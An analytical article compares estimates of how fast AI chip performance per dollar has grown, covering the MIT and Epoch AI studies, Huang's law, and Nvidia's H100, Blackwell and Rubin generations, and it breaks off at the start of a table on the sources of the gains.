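Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT looked only at Nvidia's datacenter GPUs, the chips that most AI companies use. Their dataset has 102 models released from 2007 to 2025, and they found release prices for 68 of them. The prices are the weakest part of the data, because Nvidia usually doesn't announce official prices for its best chips.

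| Measure per nominal dollar, 2007–2025 | Growth per year | Doubling time, years | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed, dense | 40.8% | 2.0 | 31-fold |
| FP16 speed, with sparsity | 49.7% | 1.7 | 57-fold |
| FP32 speed, dense | 31.3% | 2.5 | 15-fold |
| FP32 speed, with sparsity | 39.6% | 2.1 | 28-fold |
| Memory size | 9.0% | 8.0 | 2.4-fold |
| Memory bandwidth | 7.8% | 9.2 | 2.1-fold |

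The dense FP16 trend line accounts for 90% of the variation in the logarithm of performance per dollar (R² = 0.90). With 68 chips, the textbook formula gives a 90% confidence interval of roughly 38% to 44% for annual growth. The lines for memory size and bandwidth fit much less closely, with R² of 0.46 and 0.40, but growth above about 11% a year is unlikely for either.

The study's most important choice is how to treat tensor cores. The peak speeds of a GPU's tensor cores and its ordinary arithmetic units can't be added together, so for each number format Del Sozzo and colleagues use the ordinary units' speed until tensor cores support the format, and the tensor cores' speed from then on. The switch comes in 2017 for FP16 and in 2020 for FP32. Nvidia's GPUs had no FP16 hardware before 2016, so the researchers use earlier chips' FP32 speeds in the FP16 series.

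The MIT study argues that the two kinds of circuit belong in one series because they compete for the same space on the chip. Epoch AI separates them, which makes a large difference to the measured growth in raw speed. It finds 16-bit performance growing 36% a year, compared with 62% in the MIT study, although the samples also differ.

Pooling better describes what buyers got, since someone who replaced a 2015 GPU with a 2020 one did get the tensor cores. But the switch to tensor cores can happen only once. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the combined boost from FP16 hardware and tensor cores at roughly tenfold. Spread evenly over 18 years, that is 14% a year, and dividing it out of the 40.8% annual improvement leaves about 24%. This calculation is crude, since chips with tensor cores might have been cheaper without them, but it suggests that a large part of the measured trend came from one change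 in design.

The FP32 series also mixes precisions, although the researchers criticize others for doing this. From 2020 it uses TF32, which has 19 bits.

Rising prices offset much of the gain in speed. Across all the datacenter GPUs, FP32 speed grew 51.4% a year while release prices grew 14.8%, which implies that performance per dollar grew about 32% a year (1.514 ÷ 1.148 ≈ 1.32), close to the fitted 31.3%. The speed of each year's fastest GPU grew more quickly (68.7% a year in FP16), but its price also rose 22.7% a year, so its performance per dollar grew two or three percentage points more slowly than the average for all the GPUs.

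Memory bandwidth per dollar has improved more slowly than arithmetic performance per dollar because faster memory costs more. HBM first appeared in these GPUs in 2016, and bandwidth among the chips that use it has grown 26.8% a year. But bandwidth per dollar has followed nearly the same trend for HBM as for GDDR, the cheaper memory in gaming cards. Workloads limited by memory bandwidth have gained about 8% a year in bandwidth per dollar, while those limited by arithmetic have gained 41% a year in performance per dollar. Most real workloads fall somewhere in between.

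### Weighting chips by sales

In the regressions so far, a card that almost nobody bought counts as much as the H100. Epoch AI published a series in 2026 that avoids this by weighting each chip by its sales. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it calculates

performance per dollar = Σ (TPPᵢ × unitsᵢ) ÷ Σ (priceᵢ × unitsᵢ),

where i runs over 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. TPP, or total processing performance, is peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. The formula divides all the computing power sold in a quarter by all the money spent on it.

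An exponential fit to the twelve quarters gives performance per dollar growth of 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%) in constant 2025 dollars, a doubling every 1.7 years. Without the inflation adjustment, the rate is 45%. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated on November 5, 2026, still gives 49% as its main figure.

The growth was very uneven. Applying the formula to Epoch AI's figures for each group of chips gives the averages below. GB200 and GB300 belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100's.

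| Quarter | Average performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | GB200 and GB300 share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 2023 Q3 | 0.87 | 0% |
| 2024 Q1 | 0.94 | 0% |
| 2024 Q3 | 1.03 | 0% |
| 2024 Q4 | 1.29 | 20% |
| 2025 Q1 | 1.60 | 47% |
| 2025 Q2 | 1.96 | 60% |
| 2025 Q3 | 2.27 | 72% |
| 2025 Q4 | 2.32 | 79% |

Epoch AI estimates that the average performance per dollar of chips bought grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. Almost all of the growth comes from that move. Epoch AI gives most chips a single price for the whole period, so a GB200 has nearly the same performance per dollar in every quarter, and the average rises only when people buy better chips. Once Blackwell had most of the market, further switching could raise the average less, and it rose just 2% in the last quarter of 2025.

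With only twelve quarters of data, the 49% estimate also depends on the method used. From the first quarter to the last, the average rose 2.5-fold in two and three-quarter years, or 40% a year. The fitted line is steeper because the flat stretch comes first and the jump comes late. The 90% interval comes from resampling the same twelve quarters, so it doesn't account for the possibility that these years were unusual. They include one complete change of chip generation and part of another.

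The number format can also affect a chip's TPP score. TPP multiplies speed by bit width, which normally cancels the benefit of lower precision, so a chip that runs FP8 twice as fast as FP16 gets the same score for both. The GB300 is an exception. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that the B300, which belongs to the same Blackwell Ultra family, performs 14,000 trillion FLOP/s in FP4 but only 4,500 trillion in FP8, so its TPP score (in trillions) is 56,000 in FP4 and 36,000 in FP8.

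Epoch AI seems to have used the GB300's FP4 score, since it rates the chip at roughly 200 times the P100, and the FP8 score would make that ratio about 120. The P100 performs 19 trillion FP16 operations per second, which gives it a score of about 300. Refitting the line with the GB300's FP8 score lowers the growth rate from 49% to about 40% a year. Buyers who can't use FP4 therefore gained a good deal less from the latest chips than the main figure implies.

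Prices are another weakness. Google and Amazon design their own chips and didn't sell them directly in the period covered, so Epoch AI uses what they pay their manufacturing partners, whereas Nvidia's prices include its margin. This is partly why Google's TPU v6e scores 5.9 in the last quarter and the GB300 only 2.3. An outside buyer would probably pay more for the TPU than Epoch AI assumes. This mostly affects the level of the series rather than its growth rate. Counting only the Nvidia chips that Epoch AI lists separately, start-to-end growth is 46% a year, compared with 40% for all chips.

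Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of peak speed was therefore delivering about 1.8 times as much of that work as a year earlier, even though memory's slow growth suggests that peak specifications overstate progress.

### Huang's law

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has described much faster progress, and people call his claim Huang's law. Epoch AI tested a version of it in 2022 as a 25-fold improvement every five years, or 90% a year. At the Computex trade show in 2024, Nvidia presented a 1,000-fold gain in AI computing over eight years, which Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate as 138% a year.

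Both numbers in that comparison are real specifications. The P100 of 2016 performed 19 trillion FP16 operations per second, and the B200 of 2024 performs 20,000 trillion FP4 operations per second with sparsity. But the comparison mixes number formats and omits price. The table removes one difference at a time, using the B200's dense FP16 speed of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s and nominal prices of $5,700 for the P100 and $40,000 for the B200.

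| P100 (2016) to B200 (2024) | Gain over eight years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 to FP4 with sparsity | 1,053-fold | 139% |
| FP16 to dense FP4 | 526-fold | 119% |
| Dense FP16 on both chips | 118-fold | 82% |
| The same, per dollar | 17-fold | 42% |

The last row is almost the same as the MIT study's 40.8%, so Huang's law and the academic estimates are broadly consistent about the hardware. Number format and sparsity account for a factor of about nine of the difference, and the higher price for another factor of seven. Even the 118-fold gain partly reflects tensor cores, which the P100 lacked.

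Comparisons that mix number formats also appear in more neutral sources. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, states that the H100 performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar as the P100. At the prices it gives, $34,000 for the H100 and $5,700 for the P100, this is true only if the H100 runs FP8 and the P100 runs FP16. If both run FP16, the gain is about ninefold over six years, or 43% a year instead of 60%.

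Comparing chips by their fastest format is sometimes reasonable. If a model works as well in FP8 as in FP16, its owner gets twice as many useful operations for the money. Zheng and colleagues fitted a second line to each chip's speed at the lowest precision its tensor cores support and found that the price of a unit of speed fell 41% a year, a 69% annual gain in performance per dollar. That rate fairly describes the past for somebody who adopted every new format as soon as it arrived. Zheng and colleagues still used the slower FP16 rate for their own projections, calling it the more conservative choice.

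### Why the estimates differ

The table converts the main results to growth in performance per dollar. The intervals are 95% for Epoch AI's 2022 study and 90% for the rest. The MIT study's interval is the approximation from its R².

| Estimate | Chips and period | Format | Price basis | Growth per year | Doubling time, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022, all GPUs | 470, 2006–2021 | FP32 | List, no stated inflation adjustment | 33% (29–36%) | 2.5 |
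| Same, machine learning GPUs | 26, 2006–2021 | FP32 | Same | 40% (25–57%) | 2.1 |
| Same, top GPUs | 57, 2006–2021 | FP32 | Same | 26% (22–31%) | 3.0 |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33, 2010–2023 | FP32 | Release or derived from rental, inflation-adjusted | 39% (27–54%) | 2.1 |
| Rahman, 2024 | Leading datacenter GPUs, to 2024 | FP16 and FP32 | Share of server price, inflation-adjusted | About 30% | 2.6 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, FP16 | 68, 2007–2025 | FP16, tensor cores when available | Release, nominal | 41% (38–44%) | 2.0 |
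| Same, FP32 | 68, 2007–2025 | FP32, then TF32 | Release, nominal | 31% | 2.5 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Datacenter GPUs, 2016–2024 | FP16, tensor cores when available | Prices in Epoch AI's dataset | 43% | 1.9 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24, weighted by sales, 2023–2025 | Speed times bit width | Estimated purchase price, constant 2025 dollars | 49% (36–66%) | 1.7 |

Number format explains more of the difference between the estimates than any other factor. The estimates that count FP16 on tensor cores range from 41% to 43%, while most of those that use FP32 are between 26% and 33%. The two FP32 estimates near 40% both come from small samples of machine learning chips, and their wide intervals include 33%.

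Some of the agreement in the table is accidental. The MIT study's 31% for FP32 is close to Rahman's 30%, but the underlying trends in speed and price differ. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that FP32 speed grew 51% a year while prices rose. They list Epoch AI's figure for speed growth as 28%, slightly below its growth in performance per dollar, which implies that real prices hardly changed.

Inflation is a minor factor. It accounts for the difference between 45% and 49% in the sales-weighted series, and adjusting the MIT study's FP16 rate for inflation would bring it to about 44%. In the same kind of dollars, the two rates are only a few points apart, and the MIT rate is well inside the sales-weighted series' interval.

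The period matters more, especially for short series. In November 2026 Epoch AI was publishing a doubling time of 1.7 years on its dashboard and one of roughly 2.5 years since the early 2010s in its overview of AI chips. These figures are compatible because the first covers three years that end with a new generation taking over the market, while the second averages over more than a decade. The sales-weighted calculation would have shown almost no progress if run in mid-2024.

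Price errors also distort growth rates more in a short series. If the recorded prices of the newest chips were 30% too low, correcting them would lower a 41% annual growth rate measured over 18 years to about 38%, but a 49% rate measured over two and three-quarter years to about 31%. List prices can introduce such errors if discounts change over time.

An average that counts each chip model equally shows how the products on offer have improved. Weighting by sales shows what the typical dollar bought, which is closer to what a forecaster of total computing power wants to know, but it also reflects shortages, export rules and buyers' habits. In 2024 and early 2025, for example, buyers spent billions of dollars a quarter on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed mainly for export to China, which offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Those sales lowered the sales-weighted average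 without any change in what the technology could do.

Dense FP16 performance per dollar on datacenter GPUs has improved by about 40% a year in nominal dollars, which is the best-supported long-run rate. This estimate comes from the largest consistent sample, and comparing the P100 with the B200 gives nearly the same rate. The evidence that progress has sped up since 2023 is weak because most of the excess over 40% disappears if the GB300's FP8 score is used.

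### What a trend line can say about the future

A fitted trend is a reasonable starting point for forecasting the next few years because it averages over many products, which makes it less likely to mislead than a single impressive launch or a couple of slow years. In 2017, AI Impacts' *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow* concluded from GPU specifications and benchmark records that computing was getting ten times cheaper about every twelve years, compared with about every four years over the previous couple of decades. The twelve-year figure would mean that performance per dollar was growing 21% a year. Epoch AI's larger dataset later gave 8.2 years for a tenfold gain, and the MIT study's FP16 rate gives 6.7 years.

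Long projections are much less reliable. The only input to these regressions is time, not transistors, power or profit margins, so their projections can't account for a source of growth running out. Even if the growth rate stayed constant, uncertainty about it would compound. Over ten years, the interval for the sales-weighted series runs from a 22-fold to a 159-fold gain.

The MIT study's narrower interval only means that past data lie close to the line. A regression on single-core CPU speeds up to 2003 would also have fitted very well, but their growth rate then fell by more than half.

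AI chips have nearly exhausted the gains from using number formats with fewer bits. According to Epoch AI's overview, common AI formats have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room to go lower. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the rates they measured will continue, because reducing precision and joining several dies may soon bring diminishing returns. Without the one-time gain from FP16 hardware and tensor cores, the historical growth rate drops to 24% a year. At that rate, a dollar would buy about nine times as much computing after ten years, compared with 31 times at the full historical rate.

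## Comparing one Nvidia generation with the next, from the H100 to Rubin

Comparing two chips directly shows what a buyer gained from a particular upgrade, which a trend fitted to dozens of chips doesn't, and how much of the gain came from the silicon, the number format and the price. Nvidia has changed generations twice since the H100, first to Blackwell and then to Rubin, which reached customers in the second half of 2026. Blackwell doubled the silicon in each GPU but stayed on nearly the same process node. Rubin kept two large dies and moved to a newer node.

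### Specifications

Speeds are dense, in trillions of FLOP/s.

| | A100 | H100 | B100 | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year announced or launched | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| 16-bit speed | 312 | 989 | 1,750 | 2,250 | 2,250 | 4,000 |
| 8-bit speed | 624 | 1,979 | 3,500 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 17,500 |
| 4-bit speed | none | none | 7,000 | 9,000 | 14,000 | 35,000 |
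| Memory, GB | 80 | 80 | 192 | 192 | 288 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 2.0 | 3.35 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 19.2 |
| Power, watts | 400 | 700 | 700 | 1,000 | 1,100 | not published |
| Transistors, billions | 54 | 80 | 208 | 208 | 208 | 336 |
| Silicon area, mm² | 826 | 814 | about 1,600 | about 1,600 | about 1,600 | 1,600 or more |
| TSMC node | N7 | 4N | 4NP | 4NP | 4NP | N3P |
| Price | $12,000 | $30,000 | $30,000–40,000 | $40,000 | $42,000 | $55,000 |

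The A100's 8-bit speed is for integers, because it has no FP8 hardware. Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks run Blackwell chips slightly faster than the table shows. A GPU in a GB200 rack performs 2,500 trillion FLOP/s in FP16, 5,000 in FP8 and 10,000 in FP4, and one in a GB300 rack reaches 15,000 in FP4.

Most of the prices are estimates. The A100 and B300 prices follow from the performance-per-dollar ratios in Epoch AI's sales-weighted series, and the B300 price is for the GB300 version. The B100 price is the range Jensen Huang gave for Blackwell GPUs in March 2024. The Rubin price is Morgan Stanley's estimate of what Nvidia charges the largest cloud companies, as reported by Tom's Hardware.

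The areas of Blackwell and Rubin are also estimates. Each has two compute dies, which valley.town's *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 2* puts at about 800 square millimeters apiece. Rubin may have more silicon than that, since Nvidia counts 12 chips in each GPU, and the two compute dies and eight memory stacks account for only ten.

Nvidia has cut Rubin's memory bandwidth per GPU from the 22 TB/s specified at launch to 19.2 TB/s, a 13% reduction. It has also cut the bandwidth of NVLink, the connection between GPUs, from 3.6 to 3.0 TB/s, a 17% reduction. According to ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026), each memory connection now runs at 9.375 billion bits per second instead of about 10.75 billion. Eight stacks with 2,048 connections each therefore supply 8 × 2,048 × 9.375 ÷ 8 = 19,200 billion bytes per second, or 19.2 TB/s.

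Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026) reports that an Nvidia representative called the earlier numbers "preliminary architectural targets". The main version's peak arithmetic speeds didn't change, so a comparison of FLOP/s doesn't show the bandwidth cut. In the version of Rubin for eight-GPU servers, memory bandwidth fell further, by 26% to about 16 TB/s per GPU, and memory capacity fell to about 250 GB.

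### From the H100 to Blackwell

At $40,000, a B200 delivers

2,250 × 10¹² FLOP/s ÷ $40,000 ≈ 5.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar

in dense FP16, or 1.71 times the H100's 3.3 × 10¹⁰. The table repeats the calculation per watt, per transistor and per unit of silicon area.

| Dense FP16 speed | H100 | B100 | B200 | B100 ÷ H100 | B200 ÷ H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion FLOP/s per GPU | 989 | 1,750 | 2,250 | 1.77 | 2.28 |
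| Billion FLOP/s per dollar | 33 | 44–58 | 56 | 1.33–1.77 | 1.71 |
| Trillion FLOP/s per watt | 1.41 | 2.50 | 2.25 | 1.77 | 1.59 |
| FLOP/s per transistor | 12,400 | 8,400 | 10,800 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Trillion FLOP/s per mm² | 1.21 | 1.09 | 1.41 | 0.90 | 1.16 |

Almost all of the B200's extra speed came from its second die. Each die is about 800 square millimeters and performs 1,125 trillion FLOP/s, 14% more than the H100's single die, which is nearly the same size. Two such dies give the full 2.28-fold gain (2 × 1.14).

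An H100 buyer paid $30,000 for one large die, while a B200 buyer paid $40,000 for two. The 1.71-fold gain in performance per dollar therefore combines a 1.14-fold gain in speed per die with a 1.5-fold gain from the lower price per die. Most of the improvement came from Nvidia's pricing decisions, and the prices are the least certain numbers in the calculation. Using the H100's 2025 price of $26,000 instead of its 2023 price reduces the gain to 1.48-fold.

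The Blackwell B200 delivers less FP16 performance per transistor than the H100. It has 2.6 times as many transistors but is only 2.28 times as fast. Some of the additional transistors are used for features that an FP16 comparison doesn't measure, such as FP4 support and the link between the dies.

Energy efficiency improved more than speed per die. The B100 uses the same 700 watts as the H100 and is 77% faster. This is probably partly because it uses more silicon at a lower voltage and clock speed, the same trade that made dual-core processors attractive. The B200 has the same silicon as the B100 but uses 43% more power to run 29% faster.

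Few B100s seem to have been sold. Epoch AI's sales-weighted series has no entry for the chip and represents the whole Blackwell generation by the GB200 and GB300. Those totals may include some B100s, but nothing in the data suggests that many were sold. The B100 is still useful for comparison because it has the same power rating as the H100, but the B200 better represents what buyers received.

Number format makes a bigger difference than the choice between these two chips. The B200 offers 1.71 times the H100's performance per dollar in both FP16 and FP8. But moving from FP8 on the H100 to FP4 on the B200, a format the H100 has no hardware for, raises performance per dollar 3.4 times. Over two years, these gains equal growth of 31% and 85% a year.

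This time, memory improved slightly more than FP16 speed, with size and bandwidth both rising 2.4-fold, or about 1.8-fold per dollar. Bandwidth per dollar grew much faster than its long-run rate of about 8% a year.

### From Blackwell to Rubin

When Nvidia launched Rubin in January 2026, it claimed that the chip was five times as fast as Blackwell for inference (running a finished model) and 3.5 times as fast for training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO confirms Vera Rubin NVL72 is now in production*. Both numbers are for FP4. The fivefold claim compares Rubin's 50,000 trillion FLOP/s with Blackwell's 10,000, but Nvidia now labels Rubin's figure as sparse, while Blackwell's is dense. Rubin's figure is 2.5 times Blackwell's when both are sparse and 3.5 times when both are dense.

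Rubin's sparsity may be more useful than the older kind, though. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) of SemiAnalysis write that nobody used the earlier version because it meant pruning and retraining a model. Rubin instead zeroes half of the intermediate results while the model runs. ServeTheHome reports in *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) that Nvidia presented benchmark results at the conference in August with accuracy close to that of dense operation. The dense numbers are the safer basis for comparison until outsiders confirm this on many models.

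Rubin's gain in dense performance depends heavily on the number format. Compared with the GPUs in a GB200 rack, Rubin is 3.5 times as fast in FP8 and FP4 but only 1.6 times as fast in FP16. Rubin has 224 processing blocks, compared with 160 in Blackwell's full design. Nvidia also doubled how much data each tensor core handles per clock cycle, but SemiAnalysis lists that doubling only for FP8 and FP4, so FP16 did not get the largest improvement.

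Rubin also has 1.6 times as many transistors as Blackwell, so its FP16 speed per transistor is unchanged, while its FP8 speed per transistor more than doubled. FP16 speed per unit of area rose by up to 60%, compared with 16% from the H100 to Blackwell, though the gain is smaller if Rubin has extra silicon. So the newer node let Nvidia fit many more transistors onto dies of about the same size.

But Nvidia also raised the price. Epoch AI's ratios imply about $37,000 for each GPU in a GB200 rack, so Rubin's $55,000 is about 49% more for the same number of compute dies. Rubin therefore provides only about 9% more transistors per dollar than Blackwell.

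Most customers buy whole racks, and their prices have risen more than those of the GPUs. Nvidia's standard rack, the NVL72, connects 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs so that they work as one machine. Wing VC's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* cites reported prices of $2.8 million to $3.4 million for a GB200 rack. Estimates for a Rubin rack vary more widely:

- Bank of America puts it at about $6 million, twice the price of a Blackwell rack, according to DoNews' *英伟达Rubin服务器售价翻倍，HBM4内存成主要成本推手* (2026).
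- Morgan Stanley estimates $7.8 million, compared with about $4 million for a GB300 rack. Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Rack Priced at $7.8 Million, Double That of Blackwell!* (2026) adds that the price could fall to $6.7 million if cloud companies buy the memory modules themselves, but they would still have to pay for the modules.
- Bernstein estimates $9.1 million, as reported by Zafar, in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*, because it expects memory prices to keep rising into 2027.

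SemiAnalysis estimates the total cost of ownership per GPU-hour at $1.84 for the GB200, $2.36 for the GB300 and $3.57 for Rubin.

The next table shows Rubin's gain in each specification divided by its increase in cost. A value of 1 means a dollar buys the same amount as before.

| Cost basis | Cost ratio | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU alone: GB200 at $37,000, Rubin at $55,000 | 1.49 | 1.08 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 1.61 |
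| Rack: GB200 at $3 million, Rubin at $6 million | 2.00 | 0.80 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.20 |
| Rack: GB300 at $4 million, Rubin at $7.8 million | 1.95 | 0.82 | 1.79 | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| Ownership per hour: GB200 at $1.84, Rubin at $3.57 | 1.94 | 0.82 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.24 |
| Ownership per hour: GB300 at $2.36, Rubin at $3.57 | 1.51 | 1.06 | 2.31 | 1.54 | 1.59 |

At 16 bits, Rubin offers essentially no gain in performance per dollar over Blackwell. The results range from a 20% loss to an 8% gain, which is within the uncertainty of the prices. Someone who trains in FP16 or the closely related BF16, and whose work depends on arithmetic speed, has little financial reason to choose Rubin at these prices. In FP8, the gain is substantial on any of these cost bases, between 1.75-fold and 2.35-fold.

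The gain in the FP4 column depends on which Blackwell chip Rubin replaces. The GB300 already runs FP4 1.5 times as fast as the GB200, so a buyer replacing GB300 racks gains less. If a Rubin rack costs $9.1 million, which is Bernstein's figure, and a GB300 rack costs $4 million, Rubin delivers only 1.03 times as much FP4 performance per dollar.

The GB300's price is uncertain too. Wing VC reviewed August 2026 purchase orders priced at about $5 million a rack, and also cites reports of $6 million to $6.5 million. If GB300 racks cost $5 million or more, Rubin's advantage is larger than in the table's rack comparison.

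The GPU-only comparison may overstate Rubin's improvement. Bernstein's breakdown of the rack, as described by 卜 in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, lists 72 GPUs at $55,000 each and then adds $1.09 million for high-bandwidth memory, or about $15,000 per GPU. If the $55,000 excludes memory, a complete Rubin GPU costs about $70,000, and its FP16 gain per dollar drops from 1.08 to 0.85.

Energy efficiency follows the same pattern as cost. Bernstein rates a Rubin rack at 220 kilowatts, and a GB200 rack uses roughly 130. Peak speed per watt therefore about doubled in FP8 and fell about 5% in FP16 from the GB200 to Rubin.

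Nvidia's own figures for a whole data center look better, but they count every GPU at its peak speed while assuming settings that use less power. Its specifications list 40,000 Rubin GPUs and 1.4 × 10²¹ dense FP4 operations per second for a 100-megawatt site. At 220 kilowatts a rack, those GPUs alone would need 122 megawatts. Nvidia expects operators to fit more GPUs into the same power budget by running them at more efficient settings. It says this has little effect on real workloads, which may be true, but it makes the site's peak speed a poor measure of what 100 megawatts can deliver.

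Peak speed also leaves out some improvements. Rubin can store a model's weights in about 3.1 bits each, by keeping a 3-bit index into a small table of 8-bit values and looking up each value inside the tensor core. The multiplication still runs in FP8. SemiAnalysis calculates that the weights of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters would take about 1,090 GB, compared with about 1,490 GB in a common 4-bit format, so they would fit on four GPUs instead of six. How much accuracy is lost will depend on how well developers choose the table values.

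### Measured workloads

Published tests of Rubin mostly measure inference, in tokens per second. The results depend on how quickly each user receives tokens. A GPU produces more tokens overall when it serves many users at once, because it reads the model's weights from memory only once for the whole group, but each user receives tokens more slowly. A fair comparison therefore has to hold the speed per user constant.

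CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, published the first results for a Rubin rack in July 2026. CoreWeave ran DeepSeek R1, a language model with 671 billion parameters, using prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. At about 150 tokens per second per user, the Rubin rack produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB200 rack. Nvidia promoted the result as ten times the throughput of Blackwell.

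The results for the GB200 in that comparison were from 2025, when its software was much less developed. SemiAnalysis repeated the comparison using measurements of Blackwell that it made in July 2026 with a benchmark called InferenceX. It adjusted those measurements to count power the way CoreWeave did.

| Tokens per second per user | Rubin's tokens per megawatt ÷ 2025 GB200 | Rubin's tokens per megawatt ÷ July 2026 GB300 |
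|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | under 3 at the slowest speeds | about 2 |
| 150 | about 10 | between 2 and 4 |
| 200 | about 6 | about 4 |
| 300 | GB200 can't reach this speed | 5.4 |

The 5.4-fold advantage at 300 tokens per second is the least informative of these figures, because the GB300 can barely run the workload at that speed and can't run it at all at 350. The introduction to the SemiAnalysis article describes 5.4 as the gain over the GB200, but the article's analysis shows that the gain is over the GB300.

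The results up to 100 tokens per second are more relevant to most buyers. According to SemiAnalysis, 150 tokens per second is already about 50% faster than the "fast mode" that AI companies offer for their best models. At ordinary speeds, Rubin delivers about twice the throughput per megawatt of the GB300, close to the doubling expected from the peak FP8 specifications.

Rubin's cost advantage is smaller because it is more expensive to own. A token costs about 1.5 times as much on a current GB200 as on Rubin at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user, and three times as much at 200 to 250. A Rubin GPU-hour costs 1.94 times as much as a GB200's, so at the lower speeds Rubin must produce about 1.5 × 1.94 = 2.9 times as many tokens per GPU-hour. This is consistent with the specifications, since it lies between Rubin's gains in memory bandwidth (2.4-fold) and FP4 speed (3.5-fold), and the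 workload uses both.

In SemiAnalysis's results at 200 tokens per second per user, Rubin's cost advantage is fivefold over the GB200 as measured in 2025 and threefold over the GB200 as measured in July 2026. Software had therefore made the same GB200 hardware about 1.7 times as productive in roughly a year. CoreWeave's comparison counts that improvement as part of Rubin's advantage.

The current baseline is the right one for a company deciding what to buy in July 2026, because that company could have used the improved GB200 software. The older baseline may give a better idea of the eventual difference, because it compares both systems early in their lives, and Rubin's software is also new and should improve. On its product page, Nvidia still advertises one-tenth the cost per token of the GB200, for a different model and longer prompts.

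CoreWeave's test had other limitations. It ran on a pre-production rack, and SemiAnalysis didn't independently verify the results. The test used DeepSeek R1, an old model that few people still use. The model's size probably favored Blackwell, since Rubin's larger, faster memory helps most with models of several trillion parameters. The test also used short exchanges with a single question and answer, whereas AI agents take many turns and build up long histories.

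Later tests cover that kind of work, and their results vary even more. At Hot Chips, Nvidia presented results for DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX, a SemiAnalysis benchmark of agent workloads, with more than 140,000 tokens of context. Nvidia claimed 10 to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300, with larger gains at higher speeds per user. Nexithon Technologies reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, found an advantage of up to about 5.7-fold over the GB300, mostly at high speeds.

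These results may be compatible, because long contexts place more demand on memory and the largest ratios probably come from speeds near the GB300's limit. Rubin's advantage therefore depends on the workload, and a reasonable estimate is a factor of two for ordinary chat and much more for fast agents with long contexts.

*엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026) reports that by December 2026 Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 Rubin racks a month, or at least 72,000 GPUs. Measurements from ordinary customers should soon show which of these cases is more typical.

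### Using pairs of chips to judge a trend

Linked together, the comparisons cover about six years. The table uses the GPU prices given above, in nominal dollars. "Fastest format" means FP16 for the A100, FP8 for the H100, and FP4 for the B200 and Rubin.

| Change | FP16 gain per dollar | Gain per dollar in the fastest format |
|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100 | 1.27 | 2.5 |
| H100 to B200 | 1.71 | 3.4 |
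| B200 to Rubin | 1.29 | 2.8 |
| A100 to Rubin | 2.8 | 24 |
| Growth per year, A100 to Rubin | 19% | 70% |

The 19% annual growth for FP16 is less than half the long-run rate of 41%, mostly because the chain above starts after tensor cores arrived. As they arrived, FP16 performance per dollar rose 7.8-fold in the four years from the P100 of 2016 to the A100, or 67% a year. Without that one-time gain, the long-run rate falls to 24% a year, which is close to the chain's 19%.

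This suggests that the long-run FP16 trend may be slowing, but doesn't prove it, because the result depends on one price at each end of the comparison. If the typical A100 had cost $15,000 instead of $12,000, FP16 growth since the A100 would be 23% a year. A regression over dozens of chips is much less sensitive to a single price.

The changes between generations also vary too much for any one of them to predict the next. A forecaster extrapolating from the latest change in FP16 performance per dollar would have expected rapid progress after Blackwell and slow progress after Rubin, mainly because Nvidia lowered its price per die with Blackwell and raised it with Rubin.

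The choice of predecessor can have an even larger effect, because it changes both the gain and the time over which it is measured. GB300 sales began in the second quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's data, about 15 months before Rubin racks began to reach customers. At Morgan Stanley's rack prices, performance per dollar rose 1.79-fold in FP8 over that time, or 59% a year, and 1.20-fold in FP4, or about 15% a year. If the comparison instead starts with the GB200, which went on sale two quarters before the GB300, and assumes $3 million for a GB200 rack and $6 million for a Rubin rack, growth is 38% a year in both formats.

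Comparing pairs of chips is better for finding out where a gain came from and whether it could happen again. The effects of Blackwell's second die and the move to FP4 are clear in these calculations.

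## Where the gains of AI chips have come from

AI chips have become faster through smaller transistors, more silicon and power per chip, circuits that multiply whole matrices, numbers with fewer bits, and skipping calculations with zeros. Some of these changes can continue for years, but a forecast depends on how much of the past gain came from the ones that have a fixed limit.

### Dally's accounting

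*Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally 2023), by Nvidia's chief scientist, gives the best-known breakdown. It charts the peak inference speed of successive Nvidia chips, using lower-precision formats for later ones. The B200 figure comes from an updated chart in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally 2024).

| Chip | Peak, trillion operations per second | What was new |
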